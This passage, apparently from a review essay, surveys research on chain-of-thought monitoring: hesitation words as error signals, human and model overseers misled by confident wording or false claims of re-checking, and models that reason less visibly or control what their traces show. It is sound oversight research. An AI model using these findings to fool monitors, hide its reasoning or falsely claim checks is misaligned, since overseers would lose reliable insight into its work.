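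The scores can still be useful. A hospital deciding which answers a doctor should review needs accurate predictions but doesn't need to know why they are accurate. The reason matters when the questions or the style of the reasoning change, because a score that relies on question difficulty or style will then fail.

### A new checkpoint needs a new calibration

Developers often update models, and a model's vocabulary changes with the updates. Kou and colleagues found that openPangu-Embedded-7B wrote "wait" 1.41 times per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500, while version 1.1 wrote it 0.44 times. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 95.8%. A monitor that counted each "wait" as the same amount of doubt in both versions would have shown doubt falling by more than two-thirds, although the error rate only roughly halved.

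The same weights can also produce "wait" at very different rates. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, the OLMo-3 model at the end of RL-Zero writes "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens. At 0.6, the rate is 76.5, and 29.1% of responses hit the length limit, so some have probably fallen into repetition. The rate also changes with the prompt. The model's finished responses contained 17.1 "waits" per 1,000 tokens on the school problems of GSM8K, but only 0.22 on MMLU-Pro with worked examples in the prompt.

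Kou and colleagues conclude that the evidential weight of "wait" is "a property of the checkpoint" and advise monitor builders to calibrate on the model they are reading. This means repeating the paired test with the prompts and sampling settings in use, then using the new hit and false-alarm rates to recompute how strongly a "wait" indicates an error. Recalibrating corrects for a model that has started to write the word more readily. If the word no longer separates errors from correct steps, recalibrating can only reveal this.

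SELFDOUBT's calibration takes less work but gives less protection. It adjusts the word lists and the typical score to each model. Using only the general lists lowered the ratio's AUROC for Claude on one benchmark from 0.83 to 0.70. But the 90 calibration traces aren't labeled by whether their answers were right, so if a new version began to hedge at random, the procedure would adapt to its vocabulary without revealing that the score no longer indicated which answers were right.

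Kou and colleagues predicted that a monitor that took "wait" literally would lose precision during reinforcement learning, while one calibrated to each checkpoint would not. They planned to compare the two directly but didn't. Their paired test is weak evidence against the prediction, because the ratio of hits to false alarms rose, which would make a literal monitor slightly more precise at any fixed error rate. But errors probably became rarer as accuracy rose, which would have lowered its precision.

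### How people read flawed reasoning

A good signal helps only if the reader responds to it sensibly. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one case each, with a picture, a model's moral judgement of a scenario and the reasoning behind it. Some people saw clean reasoning, and others saw reasoning in which the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. In the table, $d'$ is calculated from the published rates.

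| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | $d'$ | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 0.75 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.22 |

People missed most of the omissions, which were also the most common fault in the ordinary model reasoning that the researchers examined. A hurried overseer is therefore likely to miss that a model skipped a check it should have made.

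The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "possibly" for a hedged version and "definitely" or "clearly" for a confident one. Readers' odds of reporting an error were about 39% lower with confident wording than with neutral wording, while trust and agreement hardly changed. If this carries over to long traces, readers will scrutinize a model less after training removes its hesitation words, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes.

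In Park and colleagues' study, trust in a model fell by about a point when its reasoning contained a contradiction or something made up, and people who reported an error tended to trust the model less, as they should. Their argument that people trust a model because they agree with its verdict, whatever the flaws in its reasoning, therefore goes too far. Moral judgements are also an unusual test, because readers have their own opinions and no answer key.

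The layout of the reasoning matters as well. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for planted errors in GPT-5's solutions, which they presented in six formats. Three of the formats show the main result:

| Format | Preferred overall by | False alarms on correct solutions | Picked the planted step |
|---|---|---|---|
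| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

The format that most people preferred was one of the worst for finding errors. However, the numbers are small. The percentages are consistent with about 25 correct solutions per format, which would make the difference in false alarms two versus five. The solutions also averaged fewer than four steps. Finding a bad step among four is a different task from finding one in a trace of several thousand words, where readers might well rely on "wait" to decide where to look. Neither study of human readers tested that.

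### When the overseer is another model

Language models now do much of this reading. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a careful-looking account of how an assistant reached its choice makes them easier to fool. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. When a recommendation broke a requirement, customer reviews on the screen always revealed it. The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed only the assistant's account. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have specifically re-examined a requirement, which was false when the recommendation broke that requirement.

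| Account shown | Flawed work rejected | Correct work rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed, with claims of checking | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| The same, plus a specific claim of re-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every error regardless of what the assistant said about its checking. But the more checking it said it had done, the stricter their standard became and the more correct work they rejected. The worst case was Qwen3-Next-80B, which went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, and was almost as confident in its wrong rejections as in its correct acceptances. Two Claude Opus models changed much less.

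The overseers rejected correct work partly because they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two-thirds, but three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew more detailed. When no review confirmed that a restaurant met a requirement, some of them treated the restaurant as having failed it.

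This suspicion can lead an overseer to raise too many false alarms. Chen and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad work are equally common, adding the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

This is reassuring about gullibility only where the evidence is in plain view. With detection already at 99%, the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement, and it included no errors that the overseer would have had to search for. The accounts were also templates that reported successful checks, not raw traces with doubts and reversals, and a model overseer might respond differently to "Wait, that can't be right". The experiment does show that claims of checking can change an overseer's judgement when the work hasn't changed, so developers who test a monitor should measure how much correct work it rejects as well as how many errors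 it catches.

### How readable traces will remain

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, makes the best-known case for reading traces. It argues that on hard enough tasks a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory, so some of what it intends will pass through text that people can read. Models may also write out their thinking when they don't need to. The paper recommends monitoring as one safeguard among several, and warns that it is fragile. More reinforcement learning could push the text away from ordinary language, training that rewards good-looking reasoning could make that reasoning less honest, and models with new designs could reason without text.

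This argument requires the content of the reasoning to affect the result, but it doesn't depend on hesitation words. A model can do essential arithmetic in its trace while scattering "wait" through it at random. The evidence of silent corrections and decorative steps is a bigger problem for the argument, because it shows that the written reasoning can differ from the computation that produces the answer. However, most of that evidence comes from problems that the models may not have needed to write out in full.

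More recent findings suggest that models have less need to write out their reasoning than they used to. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that recent models can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to, and it says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

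Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that continues, developers will have to re-examine how much of the reasoning is still written down with each new base model, even if they don't change the later stages of training.

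Traces without "wait" were the most reassuring kind in SELFDOUBT's tests, but the models tested still did much of their work in text. A model that works out more of the answer internally may also make and correct more of its mistakes there. If so, a trace without "wait" would be weaker evidence that nothing had gone wrong.
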